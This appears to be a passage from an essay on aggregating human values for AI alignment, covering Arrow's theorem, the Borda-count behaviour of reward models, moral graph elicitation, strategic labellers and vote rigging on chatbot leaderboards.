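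Wentworth and Lorell distinguish values from the data, but they don't think values exist independently of the reward signals. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values to a fictional character, whom readers can learn about and make predictions about even though he doesn't exist. In their view, a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent set of values compactly describes many of the person's reward signals. They acknowledge that there may be no such set. This test is close to the one Dennett applied to gliders in the Game of Life, and if the test is right, data determine values.

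The theory also distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. If having a child changes what someone finds rewarding, and the change lasts for years, describing the signals well requires two sets of values, one for before and one for after. If an ambitious man discovers that he hates hurting others to get ahead, and can tell that he would always have hated it, then he had misjudged his values and they hadn't changed.

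Drugs are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the signal, like a television screen that suddenly goes half blue. A reader objected that some people say they love the drug. According to this reader, people call the rush a fault when they dislike the thought of themselves pursuing it, and something they want otherwise. If so, we can't tell from the signal which feelings are evidence and which are interference.

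Stuart Armstrong raised a more general doubt in *Learning values, or defining them?*. He thinks that most procedures for learning someone's values actually define those values, so we should ask whether the definition is a good one. He compares them to the question of whether Argentina properly beat England in the 1986 World Cup, after Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. Everyone knows what happened, so the answer depends on what "properly beat" means. Whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars, by contrast, has a definite answer even if nobody ever finds out.

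Compactness is a natural way to define values, but it may not pick out a single set. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the simplest explanations of a person's actions can attribute opposite wants to that person. Feelings may be better evidence than actions, because pleasure seems inherently positive and disgust inherently negative. But someone still has to decide which signals to include. A smoker who counts the relief each cigarette brings will get a different answer from one who excludes it as an effect of nicotine.

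### Reasons, and what is left when they are on record

In a 1977 essay, the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished two ways of weighing desires. In *weak evaluation*, a man who wants both lunch and a swim may swim first so that he can enjoy both. In *strong evaluation*, he judges the desires themselves. For example, he would like to humiliate a rival but holds back because he thinks spite is base. Rearranging his day can resolve the conflict between lunch and the swim, but it would not make him content to be spiteful.

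Edelman and colleagues, drawing on Taylor, argue that preferences record what a person chose but not why. Preferences also leave out the connections between values, such as caring about honesty because it makes trust possible. People rely on these connections when they argue and when they change their minds. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might decide that both are ways of respecting the person they are talking to, and use that to work out when each should take priority.

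One reply is that reasons can be recorded too. Edelman and colleagues describe a method in which a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would attend to in choosing how to respond to her, rather than collecting slogans like "pro-life". People might mention whether the words were kind or supportive. A database could store these answers along with people's reasons for thinking one value wiser than another. If the problem is that comparisons leave information out, collecting more information would fix it. The argument from reasons is therefore a strong objection to existing datasets but a weak one to data in general.

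A record of reasons can still be inaccurate. Some of Wu's participants explained in detail why they had preferred an answer they had rejected. An interviewer can reduce this problem by interviewing the same person again later, or by checking whether someone who claims to care about kindness notices unkindness in other cases.

Recording a reason also does not show that it is a good one. Suppose a man says that he keeps his dog chained up because dogs exist to guard houses. An interviewer can record this, along with the fact that his neighbours find it convincing and what he would say if challenged. Every entry may be correct, but a reader will still have to judge whether guarding houses justifies keeping a dog chained up. That judgement could be recorded too, but the next reader would have to judge whether it was right.

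Someone who holds that data fix values can accept this. If Lewis is right, the answer depends on what people would want to want after imagining the dog's day, and a complete record would contain that. But the answer would be of limited use to the man himself. Suppose an infallible program predicted that after a year of thought he would decide to unchain the dog. He could treat this as good evidence that he had overlooked something, but he would not know what. If he unchained the dog only because of the prediction, he would be trusting a forecast without yet seeing why the dog's thirst was a reason to do it.

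## Combining many people's values into one target

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that combines many people's preferences or judgements into one. Five neighbours who disagree about smoking in their shared courtyard need such a rule no matter how well an observer understands each of them. Voting is an aggregation rule, and so is training a reward model on thousands of contractors' comparisons.

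In the version of this problem that economists have studied most, each person ranks the options, and a procedure combines these rankings into one for the group. The obvious procedure is to compare the options in pairs by majority vote, but this can fail with only three people. Three people might be choosing a rule on smoking, for example. Anna wants a complete ban, then a smoking corner, then no rule. Ben wants the corner, then no rule, then the ban. Carla's window overlooks the corner, so she wants no rule, then the ban, then the corner. Two of the three prefer the ban to the corner, two prefer the corner to no rule, and two prefer no rule to the ban. Whatever they choose, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

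### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. He set out conditions that a good one should meet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

- The procedure works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
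- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's preference.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put anything else.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options breaks the rule against cycles, and procedures that avoid cycles break one of the other conditions.

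The theorem shows only that every procedure gives up at least one condition, and a group may be able to spare one. For example, few groups need a procedure that can handle every possible set of rankings. If all the neighbours saw the options as running from strict to lenient, and each preferred whatever was closer to their own favourite, majority voting would never produce a cycle. The cycle arises because Carla dislikes the middle option most. The political scientist William Riker and his followers therefore went too far when they concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

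But Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, warns that real disagreements often lack this kind of order, especially when people are dividing something up. If three people vote on how to share a cake, two can always outvote the third and take more for themselves, and the loser can then offer one of the winners a better deal. Arrow also assumes that each person can rank all the options, which the woman choosing between nursing and sculpture could not do.

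### Comparing one person's gains with another's losses

Rankings leave out how much people care. Anna may want the smoking ban because smoke gives her asthma attacks, while Ben would only have to walk to the street to smoke. Arrow left this out deliberately. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins had persuaded many economists that nobody can compare different people's feelings, since "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Arrow agreed that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense.

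Sen argues that Arrow's result depends on this lack of information, and distinguishes two kinds. The first is how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Adding only this doesn't remove the impossibility. The neighbours could score every option out of 100, and the theorem would still hold if nobody could say how Anna's points compare with Ben's. The second is how well off people would be compared with one another. Even a rough comparison of who would be worse off is enough to escape the theorem. A group could then choose the option under which the worst-off person does best. If Anna would be worse off with smoke in the courtyard than anyone would be under a ban, this rule selects the ban without measuring anybody's utility.

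The comparisons need not be exact either. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at watching Rome burn surely came to less than the combined misery of everyone else in the city. Or suppose three non-smoking neighbours would each gain 4 points from a smoking ban and two smokers would each lose 3. Nobody knows how a smoker's point compares with a non-smoker's, but the gains add up to 12 and the losses to 6, so the ban increases the total as long as a smoker's point is worth less than twice a non-smoker's.

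Sen answers Robbins with Donald Davidson's argument that people can hardly understand anyone else's feelings without comparing them with their own. But he would still rather compare what people are able to do than how they feel, because people who have long gone without something may have learned not to want it.

Someone who accepts full comparisons can simply add up everyone's utilities, and in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for doing so. He assumed that each person's preferences, including their preferences between gambles, follow expected utility theory. He assumed that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. From these assumptions he proved that the group's utility for an option *x* must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

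*W*(x) = *w*₁*u*₁(x) + *w*₂*u*₂(x) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(x).

The result is striking because none of the assumptions mentions adding. But the theorem doesn't provide the weights. Say that Anna's utility is 1 for the ban and 0 for the corner, and Ben's is the reverse. With equal weights, the two options tie. Ben's preferences would be the same if we wrote his utilities as 10 and 0, but the corner would then win by 10 to 1. Equal weights therefore have no clear meaning until someone decides how Ben's points compare with Anna's. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. A common shortcut is to set everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0, but that gives Ben's walk to the street the same importance as Anna's asthma.

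Some critics reject the assumption that a group should follow expected utility theory. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond pointed out that this assumption rules out an ordinary idea of fairness. If Anna and Ben want the courtyard's only storage room equally badly, a sum of utilities makes giving it to Anna as good as tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin toss is better.

### How a reward model counts votes

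Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons rarely say which aggregation rule they are using, but the mathematics of the training implies one. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that, in machine learning generally, the formula a system minimises during training also determines how it combines data from different people.

Suppose the five neighbours are considering three proposals: a ban (A), a smoking corner by the gate (B) and a smoking corner by the bins (C). Three of them rank A over B over C, and the two smokers rank B over C over A. A majority of three to two therefore prefers A to each alternative. The *Borda count* is a voting rule that instead gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

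| | A (ban) | B (gate) | C (bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three who rank A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two who rank B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. Their proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of options is equally likely to come up, and the model can give each option any score.

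This happens because the Bradley-Terry formula has to place all three proposals on one scale. Training adjusts the scores until each proposal's predicted share of wins, averaged over its rivals, matches its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the proposals by their average share of wins, which is the Borda order. For the five neighbours, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A and C about 1.2 below A.

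| Comparison | Neighbours who prefer the first | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The averages are right. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons in both columns, and B wins 70 per cent. But the model predicts that most people prefer B to A, when most prefer A to B, and no amount of further data will correct it. (The three who want the ban could put A back on top by misreporting their rankings.)

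B might still be the better choice because it is nobody's last choice, whereas the ban is the worst outcome for two people out of five. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over ones that a narrow majority wants and others strongly oppose. Critics reply that it therefore favours bland options over distinctive ones.

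The way B wins is harder to defend. If nobody had proposed C, the corner by the bins, A would have won by three votes to two. All five neighbours think C is worse than B, so it had no chance of being chosen, yet adding it changed the winner. Arrow's last condition rules out this kind of effect. It happens because a comparison counts a slight preference for the gate over the bins as much as a strong feeling about smoking. If the extra proposal had been a second version of the ban, starting a month later, A would have beaten B by 6 points to 4.

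### What researchers have proved since

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that links the two methods to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Their review also covers what happens when real training doesn't meet the ideal conditions.

One departure is that developers often collect several people's answers to the same comparison and keep only the majority's, treating the rest as noise. In the courtyard example, this turns "60 per cent prefer A to B" into "A is better than B". A reward model trained on the result ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Option A wins both of its contests, so the outcome changes from the corner to the ban.

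Near-duplicates are a particular problem with language models, which can paraphrase one answer endlessly. Each paraphrase adds weight to the comparisons between that answer and the others, so the scores depend partly on how many paraphrases the model happened to produce. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the review describes, proved that giving less weight to answers with many others close to them solves this. But someone must first decide when two answers count as close, and the two smoking corners might seem the same to a visitor but quite different to Carla.

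Real reward models also can't score each answer independently. They compute scores from features that many answers share, so raising the score of one answer raises others too. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can score one answer above another even when everybody prefers the second. This happens when the unanimous comparison conflicts with many others that matter more to the overall fit. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The Borda count itself never ranks two answers against a unanimous preference.

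The most serious limitation is that comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 50. Mentioning it is then worth 9.2 points on average, but four users in five prefer the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. If the poorer students gained only 1 point, every comparison would come out the same, yet mentioning the grant would lose 0.6 points on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. They also caution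 that relying on average utility can give a great deal of power to a few people with extreme preferences.

Halpern's team measure the damage by dividing the average utility of the best possible answer by that of the answer the system chooses, with everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst-case ratio depends on β, which sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. When β is large, this ratio is at least about β for a standard reward model, and at least about half of β for any method that uses a single anonymous comparison from each person.

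*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves that limit. It looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat in a head-to-head vote, without using scores. In the courtyard it would always choose A, because a majority prefers A to every other option. For Anna, Ben and Carla, whose combined preferences form a cycle, it would choose each option a third of the time. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers the same question for thousands of people, but less so for neighbours who need to know which rule applies today.

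Asking each person slightly more questions may help more than finding a better formula for combining their answers. If people split evenly between two answers, it could mean that nobody cares or that two camps care a great deal. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, but two can, given some assumptions about what drives people's preferences, because in a divided population each person's answers will be consistent with each other. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

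Siththaranjan's team tried a different remedy: the model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some people compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model that predicted spreads, and judged each answer by the low end of its spread, did so for only 13 per cent. It recognised helpful answers with 66 per cent accuracy, against 68 for the standard model. The method detects disagreement without a record of who disagreed or why, but judging by the low end is itself an aggregation rule that gives a near-veto to whoever likes an answer least.

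### Asking which values are wiser

Some researchers think preferences should not be aggregated at all. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested *moral graph elicitation*, a method based on Joe Edelman's theory that values are policies of attention. They recruited 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions were the Christian girl's about abortion, a parent's about how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

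The method has four steps:

1. A chatbot asks the participant what an AI system should pay attention to when it answers. If the participant offers a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", it asks about choices they have made themselves or about people they admire.
2. The chatbot turns the replies into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit.
3. Participants read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who move from one card's value to another's, and say whether each person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows make up the *moral graph*.
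4. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, finds the winning values for each kind of situation. A card scores well if arrows lead to it from other cards that score well.

The last step lets votes build on one another. If people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, the support for A also counts towards D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question, and so on.

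The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought their value was placed fairly, even though other people had often judged another value wiser. On the abortion question, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Women who had considered an abortion expressed this value more often than any other. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance.

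These results are promising, but the evidence for wisdom is thin. The finding about expertise concerns one value on one question, and it comes from about 60 conversations, roughly 22 per cent of which expressed that value. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a persuasive story can sway people. They also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so participants approved of a diagram rather than a chatbot's behaviour.

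The agreement is also narrower than it sounds. One card from the more conservative side says to help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience, while one from the more liberal side says to help her make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Supporters of each could accept the other as good advice for a chatbot and still disagree completely about abortion. That may be enough for a chatbot, which can answer the girl without settling what the law should be.

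Klingefjord's team say they do not want an "aggregative" mechanism, because averaging would discard what people have learned, but their method does aggregate judgements about which value improves on which. People can give reasons for these judgements more easily than for a click. An arrow between two values needs a majority, and PageRank uses the arrows to pick the winning values. Where people continued to disagree, about 4 per cent of the time, the team left the conflict out of the graph. They suggest that such cases may need separate models or an ordinary vote.

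### Several agreements instead of one

A group that cannot agree can also split into smaller groups. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes each person with two sets of numbers. One records how well the person thinks each option serves each value, and the other records how much each value matters to them. Each person also has a tolerance, which limits how far they will move from their own numbers to reach an agreement. A program links people whose numbers are close enough and gradually moves those numbers closer together, dropping any link that would take either person beyond their tolerance. Each remaining cluster settles on its own agreement.

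The researchers applied this to 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy in 2020. The loosest tolerance produced one group, and tighter ones produced 3, 8 and 45. They also applied it to countries in the European Values Study, using answers about religion, divorce and same-sex parents. At a medium tolerance, the countries formed two groups, one mainly in Eastern Europe but including Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly in the West.

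Allowing several agreements instead of one gives people agreements closer to their own views. At the middle tolerance, far fewer of the Dutch participants ended up with weights very unlike their own than under methods that seek a single agreement. But this result is nearly inevitable, because the study measures a person's utility by how near the agreement is to the numbers they started with. Smaller groups therefore tend to score better, and a group of one scores perfectly. At the tightest tolerance, many of the 45 groups had only one member. The researchers also set the tolerances themselves, based on the distances between participants, so the study doesn't show how far real people are willing to compromise.

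The method does not produce a single answer. When it used eight groups, one ranked becoming the Netherlands' supplier of sustainable energy as the best of six policies, and another ranked it last. The researchers suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas. That would work if people who agree live near one another, but it would not help the neighbours, who have only one courtyard.

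An AI system can be divided among people with different values more easily than a town can. Halpern and colleagues describe proposals to train a separate reward model for each group of users, or to adjust one model to each person. They warn that this could narrow what users read and reinforce their existing beliefs. It also doesn't help people outside the conversation. For example, if a landlord and a tenant each had an assistant fitted to their own values, the two assistants would still have to agree on the rent.

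### Writing the principles down

Developers can also decide how a system should behave and write it down, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec that it updated in October 2026. This has advantages over counting comparisons. Anyone can read a written principle and object to it, unlike a reward model, which nobody can read. A principle can also protect people whom a count would overlook. A rule that a college adviser must mention any financial aid a student might qualify for solves the problem of the Pell Grant without measuring anyone's utility. And Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out people with different values accepting the same document, as Gabriel hopes they will.

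But the writers still have to weigh people against one another. The Model Spec's rule about the angry email, for example, lets an assistant warn the user but not overrule them. Some users would be grateful to an assistant that held the email until morning, and others would be furious. The writers chose, on behalf of all users, to make the second group's preference the default. That may well be right, since users who want the delay can ask for it.

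The problem remains when the public writes the principles. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Anthropic asked members of the public to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The statements that won broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should not give advice". People can agree on the first because it doesn't define the right thing, which is what they disagree about. The second is clear, but a chatbot that followed it would have no advice for the girl or the parent.

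Principles also conflict, and a document rarely specifies which should take precedence in every case. Halpern and colleagues note that a written constitution is itself a product of aggregation, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict. A developer may leave that discretion to an AI system that compares answers, then train a reward model on its comparisons. The Borda result then applies, with principles in place of voters. Suppose the system judges by honesty three times for every two times it judges by kindness, and the training data do not show which principle it used each time. If three answers rank A, B, C on honesty and B, C, A on kindness, the reward model will give B the highest score, even though A ranks first on honesty, which the system applied more often.

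## Manipulation by the people who supply the data

When the five neighbours rank their three proposals honestly, the Borda count gives 7 points to the smoking corner by the gate, 6 to the ban and 2 to the corner by the bins. If two of the three people who want the ban guess how everyone else will vote, they can get it by falsely ranking the corner by the gate last instead of second. The gate then gets 5 points and the bins 4, so the ban wins with 6.

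*Misreporting* means supplying false preferences or labels to change the combined result. Unlike Wu's randomly reversed labels, a strategic person's labels all shift the result in the same direction, so they don't cancel out. Other people can misreport in response. If all three supporters of the ban falsely rank the gate low and the two smokers expect this, the smokers do best to rank the bins first, because they prefer the bins to a ban.

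| Who misreports | Ban | Gate | Bins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 7 | 2 | Gate |
| One supporter of the ban | 6 | 6 | 3 | Tie between ban and gate |
| Two supporters of the ban | 6 | 5 | 4 | Ban |
| All three supporters of the ban | 6 | 4 | 5 | Ban |
| All three, and both smokers | 6 | 2 | 7 | Bins |

In the last row, the neighbours end up with the bins, which all five of them like less than the gate.

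### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The neighbours might hope to find such a rule, but Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no voting rule meets all of these conditions:

- It picks a single winner and leaves nothing to chance.
- It works whatever rankings people report.
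- At least three options can win, given suitable votes.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose favourite always wins.
- It is strategyproof.

Most people would insist on the first four conditions for any rule that picks one winner from three or more options, so they have to give up the fifth. The problem doesn't arise with two options, because in a majority vote between the ban and the gate, a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. With a third option, a voter can also help a favourite by ranking its closest rival falsely low, as the two neighbours did.

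The theorem shows only that under any such rule, somebody could gain from lying in at least one situation, not that lying helps in most votes. A group can also avoid this result by dropping one of the other conditions. For example, if everyone's preferences run along a line from strict to lenient, the group can adopt the option favoured by the person in the middle. Someone on the strict side who claims to be even stricter does not change who is in the middle.

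The neighbours could also use a *random dictatorship*, in which they draw one name from a hat and adopt that person's favourite. The ban would then have a 60 per cent chance and the gate 40 per cent. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's ballot matters only if their name is drawn, and then the option they put first is adopted.

But a random dictatorship can miss a good compromise. Suppose each of the five neighbours would most like a bench outside their own door, which would be worth 1 point to them and nothing to anyone else. Everyone's second choice is a bench under the tree, worth 0.99 points to each. The bench under the tree would be worth 4.95 points in total, but any dictator would put the bench outside their own door, for a total of 1.

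### What one strategic labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to the people who label data for AI systems. In the paper's model, the developer gives each labeller a fixed set of comparisons. Each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of certain features of the system's behaviour. A strategic labeller can answer as if their weights were different.

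Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. Both are meant for labellers who disagree, and both estimate each person's preferences separately. One method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, looks for the behaviour with the highest total utility while allowing cautiously for uncertainty. To adapt the proof to a chatbot, suppose Dana cares only about detail, Eli cares only about friendliness, and the chatbot can give either of two answers.

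| | Detail | Friendliness | Total utility if both are honest | Total utility if Dana misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the system chooses answer 1 and Dana gets 0.5. If she instead labels as though she disliked friendliness as much as she likes detail, answer 1 seems worth nothing to her, so the system chooses answer 2 and she gets 0.75.

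The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses whatever is best for the person who does worst. If Eli gives detail and friendliness a weight of one half each, he gets 0.5 from answer 1 and 0.375 from answer 2. The system therefore chooses answer 1 when both people are honest. Dana's lie works here too, because it makes her appear to get nothing from answer 1, so the system no longer chooses it.

A lie can harm others far more than it benefits the liar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system adds up five people's utilities and caps the strength of any preference at 10. Four people care about accuracy, with a strength of 2.5 each. The fifth cares only about humour. The system must choose between an accurate answer and an inaccurate poem with a trace of humour. Nobody cares whether answers rhyme, but the fifth person claims to, with a strength of 10. If the poem scores slightly higher on rhyme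 than the other answer does on accuracy, the system chooses the poem, and four people lose nearly everything they wanted so that the fifth can have a trace of humour.

In the worst case, as Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But their construction works only if the honest labellers care mildly. If the four honest labellers had each cared about accuracy with a strength of 10, one labeller's exaggerated taste for rhyme could not have outweighed them.

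### A remedy based on the median

A strategyproof method would prevent these lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labellers, any such method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total utility. The example of the five neighbours' bench comes close to this limit of one fifth, and with a hundred labellers the limit falls to one hundredth. More data does not reduce the loss, because it comes from the rule and not from errors in estimating what people want.

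They therefore also assume that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. The system then has to decide only whether people want more or less of each feature, which it can do by taking the median of their weights. For example, suppose five people's weights for longer answers are −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4. The median is 1, so the system gives longer answers. If the first person claims a weight of −300, the average falls from 0.6 to −58.8, but the median is still 1.

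In practice, the system has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The proposed method works out a range of plausible weights for each labeller and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow. Estimation errors give labellers a small incentive to lie, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The maximum gain from lying halves each time the number of comparisons per labeller quadruples, provided that the comparisons cover the full range of things the system might do.

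The method has three drawbacks. The first is its assumption, which rules out the kind of conflict that made Dana's lie worthwhile. She gained because the chatbot could give more detail only by being less friendly, and real answers often involve such trade-offs.

It also needs a lot of data. The estimation-error part of the guarantee gets worse in proportion to the number of labellers and improves only with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. With ten times as many labellers, a developer needs a hundred times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that part the same.

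Finally, the median ignores how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the average as more labellers join, so the system approaches the best total. This works only if people's weights are spread evenly around the middle. In the college adviser example, mentioning the Pell Grant gains students 9.2 points on average, but the median is a loss of 1 point however many take part.

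Other researchers have proposed paying labellers in ways that make honesty their best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

### When labels show only a direction

Ordinary RLHF may be harder to manipulate than these results suggest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a system that pools everyone's labels, fits a single set of Bradley-Terry scores, and chooses between two answers with the probabilities those scores give. They prove that its average effect on each person is the same as if it drew a labeller at random for each question and gave the answer that labeller would pick.

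If each label shows only which answer a person prefers, nobody can gain by misreporting to this system. A false label matters only when the system draws the person who gave it, and that person then gets the answer they like less.

This result differs from the neighbours' successful lie, even though a reward model and a Borda count produce the same ranking, because the outcome depends on how the system uses the scores. When two neighbours bury the gate, its share of comparisons won falls from 70 to 50 per cent, while the bins' share rises from 20 to 40 and the ban's stays at 60. A system that chooses in proportion to the scores would give the liars the bins more often and the gate less often, which would leave them worse off. A system that always picks the top scorer would give them the ban. Real assistants are somewhere between the two, because RLHF trains them to produce high-scoring answers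 but penalises them for straying far from their original behaviour, so the result is only partly reassuring.

It also fails when labels carry information about how strong a preference is. Suppose a labeller mildly prefers short answers and would naturally choose the shorter one three times in four. If she chooses it every time, the system treats her preference as stronger and produces more short answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration always benefits the labeller, and that she always benefits more by exaggerating more.

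It seems harsh to call this lying, since she does prefer short answers and is only reporting that preference more consistently. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as answering from a false set of preferences, partly so that people who only correct their own random errors don't count as manipulators.

If everyone exaggerates as much as possible, no one gains by lying any more, but the labels show only which answer each person prefers and not how strongly. The system would mention the Pell Grant only one time in five, because one student in five prefers that answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly a random dictatorship can do when a few people care a great deal and most mildly prefer the opposite.

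They found less extreme losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data were still worse off than if the system had chosen its answers by tossing a coin.

The guarantee holds only if each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and the questions used in training resemble the ones the system later faces. Each labeller's share of the labels must also be fixed in advance, whatever they report. A public website where anyone can vote as often as they like does not meet this last condition.

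### Public votes on chatbots

The website Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by public vote. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site then fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. A high rank is valuable publicity, so a developer could gain from false votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, without touching the live site, and found that a few hundred new votes could move a chatbot up the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports simulations in which a less efficient approach needed roughly a thousand. The number depended on the target. Moving the lowest-ranked chatbot up four places took 381 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked one to the top took 3,127.

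Rankings can be fragile even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove from a ranking to change its leader. They did the same for professional basketball, using game results instead of votes.

| Ranking | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the data |
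|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena, for chatbots that search the web | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were unusual, though there is no evidence that anyone cast them dishonestly. In both, one version of GPT-4 lost to a chatbot ranked below fortieth. When those votes were removed, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 and came first.

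This is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes with the whole dataset in front of them. Losing two votes at random would hardly ever have the same effect. The leader was also vulnerable because the top two were almost tied, and users lose little if a site ranks the wrong one of two nearly equal chatbots first. But a developer who wants to advertise first place may care a great deal, and a few false votes are most likely to change the order when the race is close.

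### Defences and their side effects

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that its researchers warned Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how often a user could vote, and checks for suspicious users. By January 2025 the developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

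These measures make manipulation more expensive but cannot rule it out. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that someone with enough money could hire many real people to vote. Requiring a login might also change how honest visitors use the site, since they would no longer be anonymous.

Checks on the votes themselves have a different drawback, because they can discard an honest but unusual opinion as a dishonest vote. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if it goes against a result that past votes made very likely. It reduced the effect of false votes, but the best manipulation strategies they tested still gained at least six places under the strictest setting. The filter might well also discard the two votes that decided first place in Huang's study, because both favoured a chatbot that most people ranked far lower.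 This may not matter much on a leaderboard, but in a system that learns values it would exclude the views of people who disagree with the majority.

Huang and colleagues suggest better questions, better-qualified judges and asking voters how confident they are. MT-bench, with its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, supports the first two suggestions. Asking about confidence would help if everyone were honest, and could provide some of the information about strength that simple comparisons leave out. But if the site gave more weight to confident votes, anyone who wanted to influence the ranking would always claim to be certain.

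### Whether pooling is to blame

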